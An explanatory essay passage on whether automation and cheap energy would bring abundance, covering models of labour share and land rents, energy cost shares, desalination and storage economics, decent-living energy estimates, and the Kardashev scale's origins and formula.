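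In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, so the automated share of tasks approaches 100%. Workers still end up with about two-thirds of all income. If machines take over tasks fast enough, however, capital's share of income can approach 100%. The result also depends on some tasks always being left for people. If machines can do every task, human labor no longer limits growth, and growth keeps accelerating for as long as the technology improves.

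### Cheap goods and the price of land

The weak link in those models is human work. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, asks a similar question about things in fixed supply, such as land. Song's model has three goods: an automated good, such as manufactured products; a fixed good, whose supply does not grow however high its price; and a general resource, which people can either consume directly or turn into the automated good. Making one unit of the automated good takes 1/*A* units of the general resource, where *A* is the productivity of automation.

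In one of Song's examples, each person starts with 10 units of the general resource and one unit of land. People give equal weight to land and to consuming the resource directly. The value of one more unit of the automated good, *v*′(*x*), is 2/*x*, so the hundredth unit is worth a hundredth as much as the first. People with these tastes always spend half their wealth on the automated good, a quarter on land and a quarter on the general resource.

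If the price of land is *p*, each person's wealth is 10 + *p*. A quarter of that goes on land, and there is one unit of land per person, so

*p* = (10 + *p*)/4,

which gives a price of 3.33. Productivity does not appear in this equation. If automation becomes a thousand times as productive, the automated good costs a thousandth as much and people buy a thousand times as much of it. They still spend 6.67 on it, so they have no more left over for land than before, and the price stays at 3.33. The extra demand works much like the rebound effect in energy use.

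The result changes if people eventually have enough of the automated good. Suppose nobody wants more than five units. Making them takes 5/*A* of the general resource per person, which tends to zero as productivity rises, so nearly all of the 10 units are left for other uses. With equal weights, people spend as much on land as on the resource they consume directly, so the price of land tends to 10. Each person still has one unit of land, but its price has tripled because people have more of the resource to offer for it.

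Song therefore calls the automated sector abundant only if total spending on its product falls towards zero. A lower price is not enough, because demand may grow just as fast. Even without a strict limit on what people want, spending falls whenever a 1% increase in quantity reduces the value of another unit by more than 1%. When Song simulated a reduction of 1.8%, the price of land rose by about 7.1 as productivity increased from 0.1 to 10,000. With a reduction of 0.6%, people put almost all of the general resource into the automated good, and the price of land fell by about 3.7, almost to zero, although nobody had any more land.

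The condition is a better guide to rents than to how well people live. In the example where the price of land stays at 3.33, a productivity of 10,000 gives each person more than 66,000 units of the automated good. Most people would call this abundance, but it does not meet Song's definition.

These results are theoretical, and the numbers come from simulations, not a real economy. Song assumes perfect competition, so a patent that kept the automated good's price above its cost would change the outcome. The model also has only one good in fixed supply. If high land prices led people to build more homes or move elsewhere, prices would rise less. Song suggests testing the theory with data on industries in different cities, where rents should rise when real spending on automated production falls.

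### Who owns what stays scarce

The price of land matters mainly when people own unequal amounts, because under equal ownership each person receives as much in rent as they pay. Suppose two people each have 10 units of the general resource, and one of them owns both units of land. Song's equations then give the following results once automation is very productive.

| | Demand for the automated good keeps growing | Demand is satiated |
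|---|---|---|
| Price of a unit of land | 3.33 | 10 |
| Land the owner uses | 1.25 units | 1.5 units |
| Land the tenant uses | 0.75 units | 0.5 units |
| General resource the tenant consumes | 2.5 units | 5 units |

With satiation, the tenant consumes twice as much of the general resource but has a third less land. The owner's scarcity rent, the income from owning something whose supply cannot grow, triples from 6.67 to 20. The tenant could have every manufactured product they wanted and still live in a smaller home. This is a serious problem for the idea that ownership would become unimportant once people's material wants were satisfied.

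With equal weights, the share of land a person gets is the average of their share of land ownership and their share of the purchasing power left after people have bought the automated good. Inequality in access to land therefore depends on whether the same people have the most of both. In a simulation with 200 people, dividing land ownership equally halved this inequality when the people with the most purchasing power also owned the most land. But when access had been equal because land ownership exactly made up for low purchasing power, as it might for a farmer with many fields and little cash, the same reform made access unequal.

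A government that owns the land could avoid the market by giving everyone equal points to spend on the land. Song shows that this would equalise access, but it would give someone who cares little about land as much as someone who cares a great deal. People also could not trade their points for things they wanted more.

### Checking the work and doing it by hand

Economists disagree about which human work will be the hardest to replace. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, think it will be verification, which means checking what machines have done and taking responsibility for it. They expect the cost of any task with measurable results to fall towards the cost of the computing it needs. Checking would get cheaper much more slowly, because it takes human time and experience. Income would then move to people and firms that can certify results or insure against mistakes.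 Some value would also remain in status and human connection, which they regard as hard to measure and therefore hard to automate.

Verification may be less of a bottleneck than Catalini and colleagues suggest. A computer can check a formal proof, so for some work the checking is as easy to automate as the work itself. Judging now whether a pension plan will look wise in thirty years is much harder. Catalini and colleagues warn that using one AI system to check another can create false confidence, since both may miss the same errors. They also point out that automation could make human checkers scarcer, because it would first replace the junior jobs in which people learn to judge work.

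If human time is the scarce resource, ownership is less of a problem than it is with land, since everyone has some time of their own. But few people can check the design of a bridge, so the income might still go to a small group.

In economist Pascual Restrepo's model, sufficient computing power can replace all essential human work, and labour's share of income falls to zero. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds a distinction between intellectual and physical tasks. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find hard, such as logic, are relatively easy for computers, while tasks people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, are very hard for them. In Bara's illustration, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as replacing an hour of intellectual work.

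In one example, Bara gives intellectual and physical work equal importance and assumes that computing power grows by about 22% a year. Intellectual work is fully automated after 11.5 years, and labour's share of income falls to half. Physical work is fully automated after about 92 years, when computing power has grown another ten-million-fold, and labour's share falls to zero. Labour keeps a share permanently only if some essential physical task is impossible to automate, or if computing power stops growing before machines can do all physical work. The dates are not forecasts. The example assumes a workforce equivalent to only half a million full-time workers, and with 3.5 billion both dates would come about 44 years later.

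### Can knowledge replace what is scarce?

Optimists reply that people rarely want a scarce resource for its own sake. They want light, warmth or a telephone call, and people keep learning other ways to provide these. Telephone companies used to carry long-distance calls over copper wires, and now they mostly use glass fibres. If this continues, the supply of a resource can stay fixed without limiting what people can do.

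In the model of Aghion and colleagues, the gain in output depends heavily on how easily machine work and human work can replace each other. In the example with two halves, where the elasticity of substitution was one half, a thousandfold increase in machine work did not quite double output. If the two kinds of work could replace each other fairly easily, with an elasticity of 2, the same increase would multiply output by 266. Human work would still help, but it would no longer be essential. The optimists are in effect predicting that research will keep making scarce things easier to replace.

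Song gives a further reason to think that a resource in fixed supply need not earn a lasting scarcity rent. In one simulation, both the number of computers and the demand for what they produce are fixed. As the technology improves, each computer does more, and the rent from owning them all falls from 64 to almost nothing. In another, people want more than the computers can produce under a firm limit on output, and the rent rises from 446 to 607. Owning a fixed resource pays well only while the limit keeps people from getting as much as they want. Hirsch also recognised that a fixed supply of one good matters little in practice if people can easily use another instead.

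The optimists' argument is strongest for metals and fuels, which people value for what they can do with them. It partly works for land, because tall buildings, fast trains and video calls can provide some of the benefits of a central address. It is weaker for care. A machine might one day nurse a patient as well as a person, but it could not replace a visit from the patient's daughter, whose time would still be limited. Invention can do least about rank, because a new sport gives a few more people the chance to be champions, but most of its players will still lose.

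## What would cheap and abundant energy change?

With enough energy, people can turn seawater into fresh water and desert sand into building sand. Few other resources can replace so many scarce things, which is much of why people expect cheap energy to make most goods cheap. But people already have established ways of producing most goods, and the saving on those goods depends on how much of their cost is energy.

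### The saving on what people already buy

Suppose a chair costs $100 to make, and $20 of that pays for energy, including the energy that went into the wood, the screws and the delivery. If energy became free and the workshop kept making chairs the same way, a chair would cost $80. If the price of energy halved, it would cost $90. The saving is the energy share multiplied by the fall in the energy price, so it can never exceed the energy share. In *Energy Superabundance*, a policy paper in favour of using far more energy, Vernon and Dourado (2022) expect no dramatic fall in steel prices, however cheap energy becomes, because they put coal at about a sixth of the cost of steel.

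Hulten's theorem, which dates from 1978, extends this reasoning to a whole economy. As Baqaee (2025), in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, explains, it applies to small changes in a perfectly competitive economy:

% change in total output = (the industry's sales ÷ GDP) × % change in the industry's productivity.

Oil sales are normally about 2% of GDP, so if oil producers became 10% more productive, total output would rise by about 0.2%. Surprisingly, those two figures are enough to calculate the gain, even though oil passes through long supply chains. This works because in a competitive market everyone pays the same price for oil and keeps buying until another barrel is worth only that price to them. An extra barrel is therefore worth the same wherever it goes, and its price measures what it adds to output.

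The theorem fails for large changes because they alter the industry's share of GDP. Oil sales rose from 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980, so losing the same fraction of the oil supply did four times as much damage in 1980 as in 1972. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) found that allowing for such effects almost tripled the estimated impact of the 1970s oil shocks on world output.

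Large gains tend to do less than the theorem predicts. In an essay for EconomicDynamics (2021), Baqaee compares American electricity producers with Walmart because each has sales of roughly 3% of GDP. Losing electricity would be worse than losing Walmart. Baqaee also expects a fall in electricity production to cost much more than an equal rise would bring in.

A simple model shows why. Imagine an economy in which energy makes up 5% of all costs. Let *p* be the new price of energy divided by the old one, and let *σ* be the elasticity of substitution between energy and everything else. The cost of producing everything then changes by a factor of

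(0.05*p*^(1−σ) + 0.95)^(1/(1−σ)),

or *p*^0.05 when *σ* is exactly 1.

| How easily energy replaces other inputs | Energy price falls by 90% | Energy price rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (*σ* = 0) | Costs fall by 4.5% | Costs rise by 45% |
| With difficulty (*σ* = 0.5) | Costs fall by 6.7% | Costs rise by 23% |
| Moderately (*σ* = 1) | Costs fall by 11% | Costs rise by 12% |
| Easily (*σ* = 2) | Costs fall by 31% | Costs rise by 4.7% |

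When *σ* is 1, energy's share stays at 5% whatever its price, so this row shows what Hulten's theorem would predict if people kept using the original share. When energy is harder to substitute, cheap energy helps less than that and expensive energy hurts more. In the top row, as in the chair workshop, methods never change. In practice producers do change their methods. Vernon and Dourado suggest, for example, that builders might not insulate houses if heating cost almost nothing.

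Vernon and Dourado cite a meta-analysis that found a long-run price elasticity of energy demand of −0.572, meaning that people use about 0.57% more energy when its price falls by 1%. That corresponds to a *σ* of about 0.6, which is near the row for 0.5. If *σ* stayed at that value for very large changes, a 90% cut in the price of energy would make this imaginary economy 7% or 8% richer, which is as much as an economy growing by 2% a year gains in four years.

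### Things people do not do yet

These calculations assume that people would use cheap energy much as they use energy now. Vernon and Dourado expect larger gains from activities that are now too expensive because they take so much energy. They call energy superabundant when a society uses 40 kilowatts per person. In 2019 the world average was 2.4 kilowatts, the American average 9.2 and the Icelandic 20.5. If everyone used 40 kilowatts, the total would be about 330 terawatts, which is about 17 times current use but only about 3% of the 10^16 watts that define Type I.

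At the cited elasticity, doubling the energy supply would lower the price by about 70%. For people to choose to use 40 kilowatts each instead of 2.4, the price would have to fall to about 1/137 of the original, if incomes and technology stayed the same. Superabundance is therefore hard to imagine unless people become much richer or find new uses they value more than extra amounts of the old ones.

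Much of the paper is about travel. People in very different societies travel for about 1.1 hours a day, a regularity called Marchetti's constant, so when transport gets faster they tend to go further rather than save time. A rocket could take passengers from Los Angeles to Sydney in about an hour, but it would use about 40,000 megawatt-hours of energy, compared with about 2,000 for a Boeing 747. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra energy would cost $3.8 million a flight, or $9,500 each for 400 passengers. At 1 cent, it would cost $950 each, which many people might pay to save half a day. Cheap energy would then create a new product that calculations based on present cost shares do not include.

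Electricity can also be used to turn water and carbon dioxide from the air into fuel or plastic. Vernon and Dourado estimate that ethylene, a raw material for plastic, could be made competitively this way if electricity regularly cost less than 2 cents per kilowatt-hour. Making each tonne of ethylene would take 3.14 tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air. Plastic in a landfill would hold that carbon for centuries, while synthetic jet fuel would release it within hours of take-off. Vernon and Dourado calculate that an industry making three billion tonnes of plastic a year could bury all of humanity's past emissions in 150 years. The process would remove carbon overall only if the electricity came from sources that emit very little of it. Someone would still have to pay for any carbon dioxide removal that didn't produce something to sell.

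Some uses look uneconomic even with very cheap power. One estimate in Vernon and Dourado's paper is that growing a kilogram of wheat indoors under lamps takes almost 400 kilowatt-hours. At 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $4, but a kilogram of wheat sells for about 22 cents, according to Ritchie in *How much energy does desalinisation use?* If growers cut the energy to 30 kilowatt-hours, as Vernon and Dourado imagine, they would still break even only if electricity cost less than 0.75 cents per kilowatt-hour and the building, lamps and labour were free.

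They accept that people take up the most valuable uses of energy first, so each further joule is worth less. Desert sand, for example, is too smooth for concrete, but heating it until the grains stick together would make it usable. Supplying the whole world this way would take about 34% of its present energy use. Rivers would be healthier, because builders now dig much of their sand out of them, but the concrete would be the same. World energy use could thus grow by a third with very little effect on the supply of goods.

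The 2022 paper has no section on computing. Gurses estimates that data centres used 0.7% of humanity's 19 terawatts in 2025, or about 0.13 terawatts. If they used ten times as much, world energy use would rise by about 6%. Cheaper power would lower their running costs, but it would not by itself make the chips or the buildings cheaper.

### Fresh water from the sea

Desalination is a favourable test for cheap energy, because energy is a large part of the cost and everyone needs fresh water. Most modern plants use reverse osmosis, in which pumps force seawater through a membrane that holds back the salt. Ritchie reports that producing a cubic metre of fresh water took around 20 kilowatt-hours in the 1970s and takes 2.5 to 3.5 today, while the theoretical minimum for the process is about 1. The IEA's *Wired for water* gives a wider range of 2.5 to 6 for seawater plants, including pumping and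 treatment. In 2026 the Saudi Water Authority announced a record of 1.55 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre at a plant in Yanbu, as Menon reported for the news service Zawya.

The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy (2020) breaks down the cost of reverse osmosis as about 35% energy, 35% capital, 12% chemicals, 6% maintenance and 5% filters and membranes, with labour making up most of the rest. A plant that uses 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre of water and pays 10 cents per kilowatt-hour spends 35 cents per cubic metre on electricity. With that cost structure, its water costs about $1 per cubic metre.

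| Cost per cubic metre | Electricity at 10 cents, plant runs all day | Free electricity, plant runs all day | Free electricity, plant runs 8 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $0.35 | $0 | $0 |
| Capital | $0.35 | $0.35 | $1.05 |
| Everything else | $0.30 | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| **Total** | **$1.00** | **$0.65** | **$1.35** |

Free electricity all day would make the water 35% cheaper. Free electricity for only eight hours would make it more expensive than before, because the same plant would produce a third as much water and each cubic metre would have to bear three times the capital cost. (The true figure would probably be higher still, since much of the labour cost would not fall either.)

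The cheapest desalination plants already get most of the benefit of cheap power. In 2022 S&P Global put the price of renewable electricity in Saudi Arabia at close to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. Recent bids to supply desalinated water there and in the United Arab Emirates had fallen from nearly $1 per cubic metre to below $0.30. If desalinating a cubic metre takes 3 kilowatt-hours, free electricity would lower that price by only about 3 cents.

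Capital then becomes the main cost. *Hassyan Seawater Reverse-Osmosis Project*, a web page by Dubai's electricity and water utility, DEWA, lists the lowest bid for the Hassyan plant as 36.5 cents per cubic metre of water. The plant requires an investment of 3.377 billion dirhams, about $920 million, and can produce 180 million gallons a day. Spread over 25 years of full production at 5% interest, the investment comes to about 22 cents per cubic metre, or 60% of the bid. At 10% interest, it comes to 34 cents. A rise in interest rates could therefore easily cost a plant like this more than free electricity would save.

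In California, desalinated water could remain expensive even if electricity were free. Coyote Gulch's *San Diego* (2026) puts water from the Carlsbad desalination plant at roughly $2,700 per acre-foot, or $2.19 per cubic metre. Ritchie estimates that the electricity for a cubic metre could cost about 90 cents at California's prices. Free power would then leave about $1.29, more than three times the entire Dubai bid. The comparison is rough because a bid to build a plant differs from the price a region pays for water, but electricity clearly explains only part of the gap.

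Desalinated water for drinking and washing is already cheap by the standards of rich countries. Ritchie calculates that three litres of drinking water a day would cost about $2.30 a year. Supplying eight billion people with 50 litres a day each, the World Health Organization's minimum for domestic use, would take 511 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or 1.7% of what the world generates. Not everyone could afford the cost of around $38 per person a year, which is more than half a month's income for someone living on $2 a day.

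Farms are much harder to supply with desalinated water, and they account for about 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. Growing a kilogram of wheat takes around 650 litres, which would cost 24 cents at the Dubai price, and the wheat sells for 22 cents. Even with free electricity, water from the plant in the table would cost 42 cents per kilogram of wheat. Desalination can protect cities from drought at a bearable price, but cheap electricity alone would not make it profitable to grow wheat in a desert at today's wheat prices.

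### From the solar panel to the socket

Few buyers can get power at the solar farm's price around the clock. People understood this problem long before they had good solar panels. *Solar power, from futurist speculation to business plan* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) quotes the inventor Nikola Tesla, who calculated in 1931 that a small part of the sunlight reaching the Earth could meet all human demand. Tesla thought solar power would be satisfactory except for the cost of the equipment, which had to include enough storage to supply power almost three-quarters of the time. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane had seen the same problem with wind power in 1924, and hoped for a cheap and durable battery.

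Batteries have since become much cheaper. In 2022 Vernon and Dourado thought it would not be surprising if solar panels cost $200 per kilowatt by 2030 and battery packs $50 to $75 per kilowatt-hour. At that price, a panel that produces a fifth of its maximum output on average, lasts 25 years and is financed at 7% interest would generate electricity for about 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. A battery financed at the same rate that lasts 15 years and charges and discharges once a day would add 1.5 to 2.3 cents to each kilowatt-hour it stored. Storing electricity until the evening would thus cost more than generating it, even at these prices. The figures leave out land, installation, inverters and the energy lost in storage.

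Storing electricity for the winter is far more expensive. If a battery were charged in summer and discharged only once, in January, each stored kilowatt-hour would have to cover a full year of the battery's cost, between $5.50 and $8.20. A society that wanted reliable solar power in a cloudy winter would probably build more panels than it needed in summer, bring in electricity from elsewhere, or keep other power plants in reserve. All of these add costs that the price of midday power does not include.

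The grid adds to the cost of electricity. Power lines have to be big enough for peak demand, and building and maintaining them costs much the same however cheap the electricity is, which partly explains Europe's high household bills. Vernon and Dourado also blame environmental reviews, site selection and the many officials who can veto a project for delaying power plants and transmission lines in the United States. These delays raise costs because developers pay interest on money that is not yet earning anything. Even if generation had become free after an American official promised electricity "too cheap to meter" in 1954, customers would still have had to pay for the grid.

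Poor countries may find it harder to build a grid than to generate power. Pipelines and transmission lines need a lot of capital, protection from theft, and paying customers. Vernon and Dourado therefore expect solar panels and batteries to be especially useful in places without a reliable grid. They mention water pumps, which can run while the sun shines and fill a tower for the night. A water tower is much cheaper than a battery, so solar power suits pumping water far better than lighting a hospital.

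### Jevons and the rebound effect

Energy services also become cheaper when each one uses less energy. In 1865 the British economist William Stanley Jevons argued that steam engines that needed less coal for the same work would increase Britain's total coal consumption, because people would use more steam power as it became cheaper.

Economists measure this as a rebound. Suppose lamps that use 100 units of energy become twice as efficient. The same amount of light would then take only 50 units. If people buy more lamps and leave them on longer, and use 65 units, they lose 15 of the 50 units they could have saved, a rebound of 30%. When the rebound is more than 100%, people use more energy than they did at the start, which is called the Jevons paradox.

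Modern rebounds are usually smaller than that. One survey that Vernon and Dourado cite found rebounds between 0% and 50%. Historical research found very high rebounds for freight transport from 1715 to the 1930s, for passenger transport from the 1840s to the 1920s, and for lighting in the nineteenth century. One interpretation is that Jevons was right about radical inventions but not about small improvements.

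The price elasticity of demand helps to explain the difference. Doubling the efficiency of a lamp halves the energy cost of light. If energy is the only cost and the elasticity is *e* (ignoring the minus sign), energy use changes by a factor of 2^(*e*−1). If *e* is 0.57, the modern figure for energy in general, energy use falls by about 26% instead of 50%, a rebound of almost half. Energy use rises only if *e* is greater than 1. People's demand for light, heating and travel was much more sensitive to price in the 1800s than it is today, perhaps because they had so little of each.

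Efficiency gains can improve a service instead of reducing its energy use, as happened with passenger aircraft. *Providing decent living with minimum energy* (Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues, 2020) reports that passenger aircraft in the 2000s were only as efficient as those of the 1950s. Engines had improved steadily, but airlines had replaced propeller aircraft with jets, so passengers got faster flights instead of lower fuel use. People who want abundance can count the extra speed as part of the benefit, although the result is disappointing for anyone who wants to reduce emissions.

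A larger supply can also weaken the incentive to economise. The IEA reports that during a long drought in the early 2000s, South East Queensland concentrated on reducing demand and cut its water use per person by 40% over a decade. The region around Perth instead built desalination plants, which made its water supply twice as energy-intensive, and water use fell by only about 10%. Perth's residents may have been glad to keep their gardens, but the two regions used very different amounts of energy to deal with the same shortage.

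### How much energy does a good life need?

Millward-Hopkins and colleagues estimated the least energy needed to give everyone a decent material life in 2050. They started by listing people's needs and setting a quantity for each. Every person gets 15 square metres of living space in a household of four, 50 litres of water a day, 4 kilograms of new clothes a year, and between 5,000 and 15,000 kilometres of travel a year, depending on where they live. Everyone has schools and hospitals, everyone over ten has a phone, and each household has a laptop and a fridge-freezer.

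They then multiplied each quantity by the energy needed to provide it with the most efficient technology available. Making new clothes takes about 100 megajoules per kilogram, for example, so 4 kilograms a year take 0.4 gigajoules. Supplying water where it is scarce takes up to 17 kilojoules per litre, enough to desalinate it in an efficient plant. Even at that rate, 50 litres a day take only about 0.3 gigajoules a year. Food and travel are the largest items, at roughly 3 gigajoules each. The whole list averages 15.3 gigajoules per person per year, or a steady 485 watts, about five times the power of a human body.

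Decent living for the world's population in 2050 would take 149 exajoules a year, or 4.7 terawatts. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues counted final energy, the energy that reaches users as electricity, petrol or gas, so their figure is not directly comparable with the 19 terawatts of primary energy that humanity uses now. Humanity was using about 13 terawatts of final energy when they wrote, and decent living for everyone would take a little more than a third of that. With the energy sources of that time, supplying 4.7 terawatts to users would have required about 7 terawatts of primary energy. With solar and wind power, which burn no fuel, it would require less.

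The estimate is deliberately low. It assumes that the world replaces its buildings with very efficient new ones and that people with large homes and cars give up most of their consumption. Energy use would fall by about 95% in the countries that use the most per person. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues say that models of this kind are more likely to leave something out than to count it twice. When they allowed for both higher demand and less advanced technology, the average rose to about 40 gigajoules per person and the total to just under 400 exajoules, or 12.6 terawatts, which is about as much final energy as people were already using.

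Inequality could add much more. A later paper by Millward-Hopkins, *Inequality can double the energy required to secure universal decent living*, examined worlds in which some people consume far more than they need. Doubling the original estimate gives 9.4 terawatts, still below present use, but doubling the less ambitious one gives about 25. Building the missing homes, roads and power lines also takes energy up front. Sun-Connect reports an estimate of 290 exajoules to build what the whole world would need for decent living by 2040, or about 0.6 terawatts if spread over 15 years.

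Another method is to look at how well countries do with the energy they have. Jackson and colleagues, in *Human well-being and per capita energy use* (2022), compared primary energy use with nine measures of health, prosperity and the environment. Their data covered 140 countries from 1971 to 2018, according to Stanford News' *Stanford study finds high energy use provides little benefit for health* (2022). They looked at the best results countries achieved at each level of energy use, rather than the average results, and asked where the best results stopped improving.

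Eight of the nine measures, including life expectancy, infant mortality, happiness and food supply, improved steeply as energy use rose, then levelled off at between 10 and 75 gigajoules per person. Air quality, the ninth, kept improving up to 125. World energy use averaged 79 gigajoules per person, while the average American used 284. Jackson and colleagues concluded that if the world's energy were shared equally, everyone could in principle reach at least 95% of the best results on every measure.

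The best performers show what is possible, but other countries might not be able to copy them easily. Malta and Sri Lanka did well for the energy they used, perhaps partly because of mild winters, good public health or other advantages that energy statistics do not record. The calculation assumes that only energy holds a country back. It also counts energy in the country where it is used, so the energy used to make a car in Germany counts towards Germany's total even if the car is driven in Malta. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues cite research that attributes such energy to the final consumer instead, in which the benefits level off only at 100 to 150 gigajoules per person.

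Some of the levelling off also comes from the measures themselves, because access to electricity cannot exceed 100% and self-reported happiness cannot exceed ten out of ten. Data that end in 2018 also cannot show the value of things that nobody could yet buy, such as an hour's flight to Sydney. The biogeochemist William Schlesinger infers from these results that countries like the United States probably use much of their energy frivolously. A safer conclusion is that the extra energy adds little to health or reported happiness, which leaves open how much people value their larger houses and longer journeys.

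People can be satisfied with their lives at very different levels of energy use. In Visualizing Energy's *Does more energy use lead to greater life satisfaction?*, countries with average scores above 7 on a life-satisfaction scale from 0 to 10 range from Costa Rica, at 47 gigajoules per person, to Iceland, at 672.

| | Gigajoules per person per year | Average power per person |
|---|---|---|
| Decent living in 2050, lowest estimate (final energy) | 15 | 485 watts |
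| Decent living in 2050, less ambitious estimate (final energy) | 40 | 1,270 watts |
| World average, 2018 (primary energy) | 79 | 2,500 watts |
| United States average, 2018 (primary energy) | 284 | 9,000 watts |
| Vernon and Dourado's superabundance (primary energy) | 1,260 | 40,000 watts |

If post-scarcity means that everyone's basic needs are met, it may require no growth in world energy use. The world already uses enough energy for this, yet many people still go without, so the remaining obstacles must be largely distribution, efficiency and money. Governments may find it easier to increase total energy use than to persuade rich countries to use less. If everyone caught up with the average American's energy use and nobody cut back, humanity would need at least 74 terawatts, nearly four times what it uses now.

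## What does the Kardashev scale measure, and where does humanity stand on it?

If everyone used as much energy as the average American, humanity would need nearly four times the power it uses now, but it would rise only from 0.73 to 0.79 on the Kardashev scale. The scale is coarse because Nikolai Kardashev devised it for working out how far away astronomers could detect a radio transmitter and how much information it could send them. A factor of four matters little for that purpose, since quadrupling a transmitter's power only doubles its range.

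### A problem about radio

Kardashev worked at the Sternberg Astronomical Institute in Moscow. In 1963 he suggested that CTA-102, a distant radio source whose emission varied, might be a deliberate signal from another civilization. It turned out to be a quasar, the very bright centre of a remote galaxy, according to Universe Today. The Byurakan Astrophysical Observatory in Armenia lists him as a participant in its May 1964 conference on extraterrestrial civilizations. His five-page paper *Transmission of Information by Extraterrestrial Civilizations* came out the same year. According to *The Kardashev scale*, it concentrates on how strong a signal would have to be for the radio astronomers of the time to detect it.

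Suppose a transmitter sends out power *P* equally in all directions. By the time the signal has travelled a distance *R*, it covers a sphere of area 4π*R*², and an antenna of area *A* collects only the fraction *A*/(4π*R*²). The antenna also picks up random noise from the sky and from the receiver itself, which engineers express as a temperature *T*. Kardashev used the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which, as Universe Magazine's *What information does the Kardashev scale provide us?* explains, relates the speed of transmission to the ratio of signal to noise. He allowed 100*kT* of received energy for each bit, according to Gurses, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin). The number of bits per second is then

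*PA* / (4π*R*² × 100*kT*).

Kardashev estimated humanity's total power use in 1964 at 4 × 10^12 watts. If a civilization put that much power into a transmitter, listeners 1,000 light years away with an antenna of 10,000 square metres and a noise temperature of 10 kelvin would receive one bit about every six and a half minutes. With 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the output of the Sun, the rate would be 100 trillion times higher. Kardashev estimated that all of humanity's publications contained about 100 trillion bits, so the more powerful civilization could send that much information in about six and a half minutes.

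He divided civilizations into three types according to their total power:

- **Type I:** "technological level close to the level presently attained on the earth", with 4 × 10^12 watts.
- **Type II:** "a civilization capable of harnessing the energy radiated by its own star", with 4 × 10^26 watts. His example was a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical multitude of solar collectors around a star.
- **Type III:** one "in possession of energy on the scale of its own galaxy", at 4 × 10^37 watts, the output of 100 billion Suns.

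Nielsen (2014), in *What Kardashev Really Said*, points out that in Kardashev's paper, Type II and III civilizations transmit while Type I civilizations like ours listen. Kardashev called his estimates tentative. Ćirković (2015), in *Kardashev's Classification at 50+*, likewise regards the scale as a practical guide to what searches might find, not a deep theory of extraterrestrial intelligence.

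Sending a signal takes so much power because it is broadcast in all directions. The Soviet astronomer L. M. Gindilis compared the alternatives in a chapter of Kaplan's *Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (1971, first published in Russian in 1969). Gindilis put humanity's power at about 5 × 10^12 watts and found that a continuous broadcast using all of it would not reach even the nearest stars unless the listeners' antenna pointed at us. But if two civilizations 1,000 light years apart aimed large antennas at each other, about 1,000 kilowatts would be enough to send one bit per second. A 100-word message would use about 700 kilowatt-hours, which Gindilis priced at 28 rubles.

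This contrast still holds with modern equipment. Gray (2021) estimates in *How Far Can Civilization Go?* that a broadcast would need around 10^15 watts for the 100-metre Green Bank Telescope to detect it from 1,000 light years away. A transmitter with a 500-metre dish aimed at one star at a time would need only about 10^8 watts, a tenth of the output of a big power plant. A civilization therefore needs enormous power mainly when it does not know where its listeners are. Kardashev's types are a reasonable guide to which civilizations could broadcast to unknown listeners, but they are of little use in judging which could talk with a neighbour they had already found.

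### Sagan's decimals

Kardashev's types are too far apart to show any change in humanity's position, since Type II requires 100 trillion times as much power as Type I. In *The Cosmic Connection* (1973), the American astronomer Carl Sagan proposed decimal types instead. Type 1.0 would use 10^16 watts, Type 1.1 would use 10^17, and so on, which implies 10^26 watts for Type 2.0 and 10^36 for Type 3.0. Sagan rated humanity at about 0.7 at the time.

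Sagan described the power his scale measures as power "for interstellar communication". If taken literally, that would put humanity at about zero, because the planetary radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico transmitted about a million watts, which scores zero on his scale. Humanity reaches 0.7 only if all its energy use counts, including its cars and steel mills. Kardashev also counted total consumption, as later writers generally have.

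Sagan gave no equation. The earliest one that anyone seems to have traced is in a Wikipedia article from November 2004. The usual form is

*K* = (log10 *P* − 6) / 10,

where *P* is power in watts. The logarithm, log10 *P*, is the power to which 10 must be raised to give *P*, so it goes up by 1 whenever *P* grows tenfold. Dividing by 10 means that a tenfold increase adds only 0.1 to *K*. A whole step therefore takes ten tenfold increases, or a factor of ten billion. Subtracting 6 makes 10^16 watts come out at exactly 1.

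The factor of ten billion is a convention. Sagan described it as the approximate gap between Kardashev's types, but Kardashev's figure for Type II is 100 trillion times his figure for Type I, and his figure for Type III is 100 billion times his figure for Type II. Ten billion fits the Earth, the Sun and the Milky Way better. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much power as the Earth receives from it, and estimates of the Milky Way's output range from 23 billion to 67 billion times the Sun's. Ten billion is a fair compromise between those ratios.

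World energy supply in 2025 was 600.3 exajoules, which averages 19 terawatts, or 1.9 × 10^13 watts. The logarithm of that is 13.28, so humanity's present score is

*K* = (13.28 − 6) / 10 = 0.73.

The same formula can be applied to Kardashev's own figures.

| | Kardashev's power (watts) | *K* | Power in Sagan's version (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | 4 × 10^12 | 0.66 | 10^16 |
| Type II | 4 × 10^26 | 2.06 | 10^26 |
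| Type III | 4 × 10^37 | 3.16 | 10^36 |

The requirement for Type I became 2,500 times higher, so humanity, which had been Type I by definition in 1964, no longer qualified. The requirements for Types II and III stayed roughly the same.

### How Type I changed its meaning

By Kardashev's definition, humanity reached Type I sixty years ago and now uses nearly five times the power that Type I requires. Few accounts of the scale mention this. Centauri Dreams' *Toward Kardashev Type I* (2022), for example, attributes a threshold of 10^16 watts to Kardashev and then discusses when humanity might reach it.

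Many people now understand Type I as the ability to use all the sunlight that reaches a planet, which for the Earth is about 1.74 × 10^17 watts. Sunlight delivers 1,361 watts to each square metre facing the Sun above the atmosphere, and the Earth intercepts it over a disc of about 128 trillion square metres.

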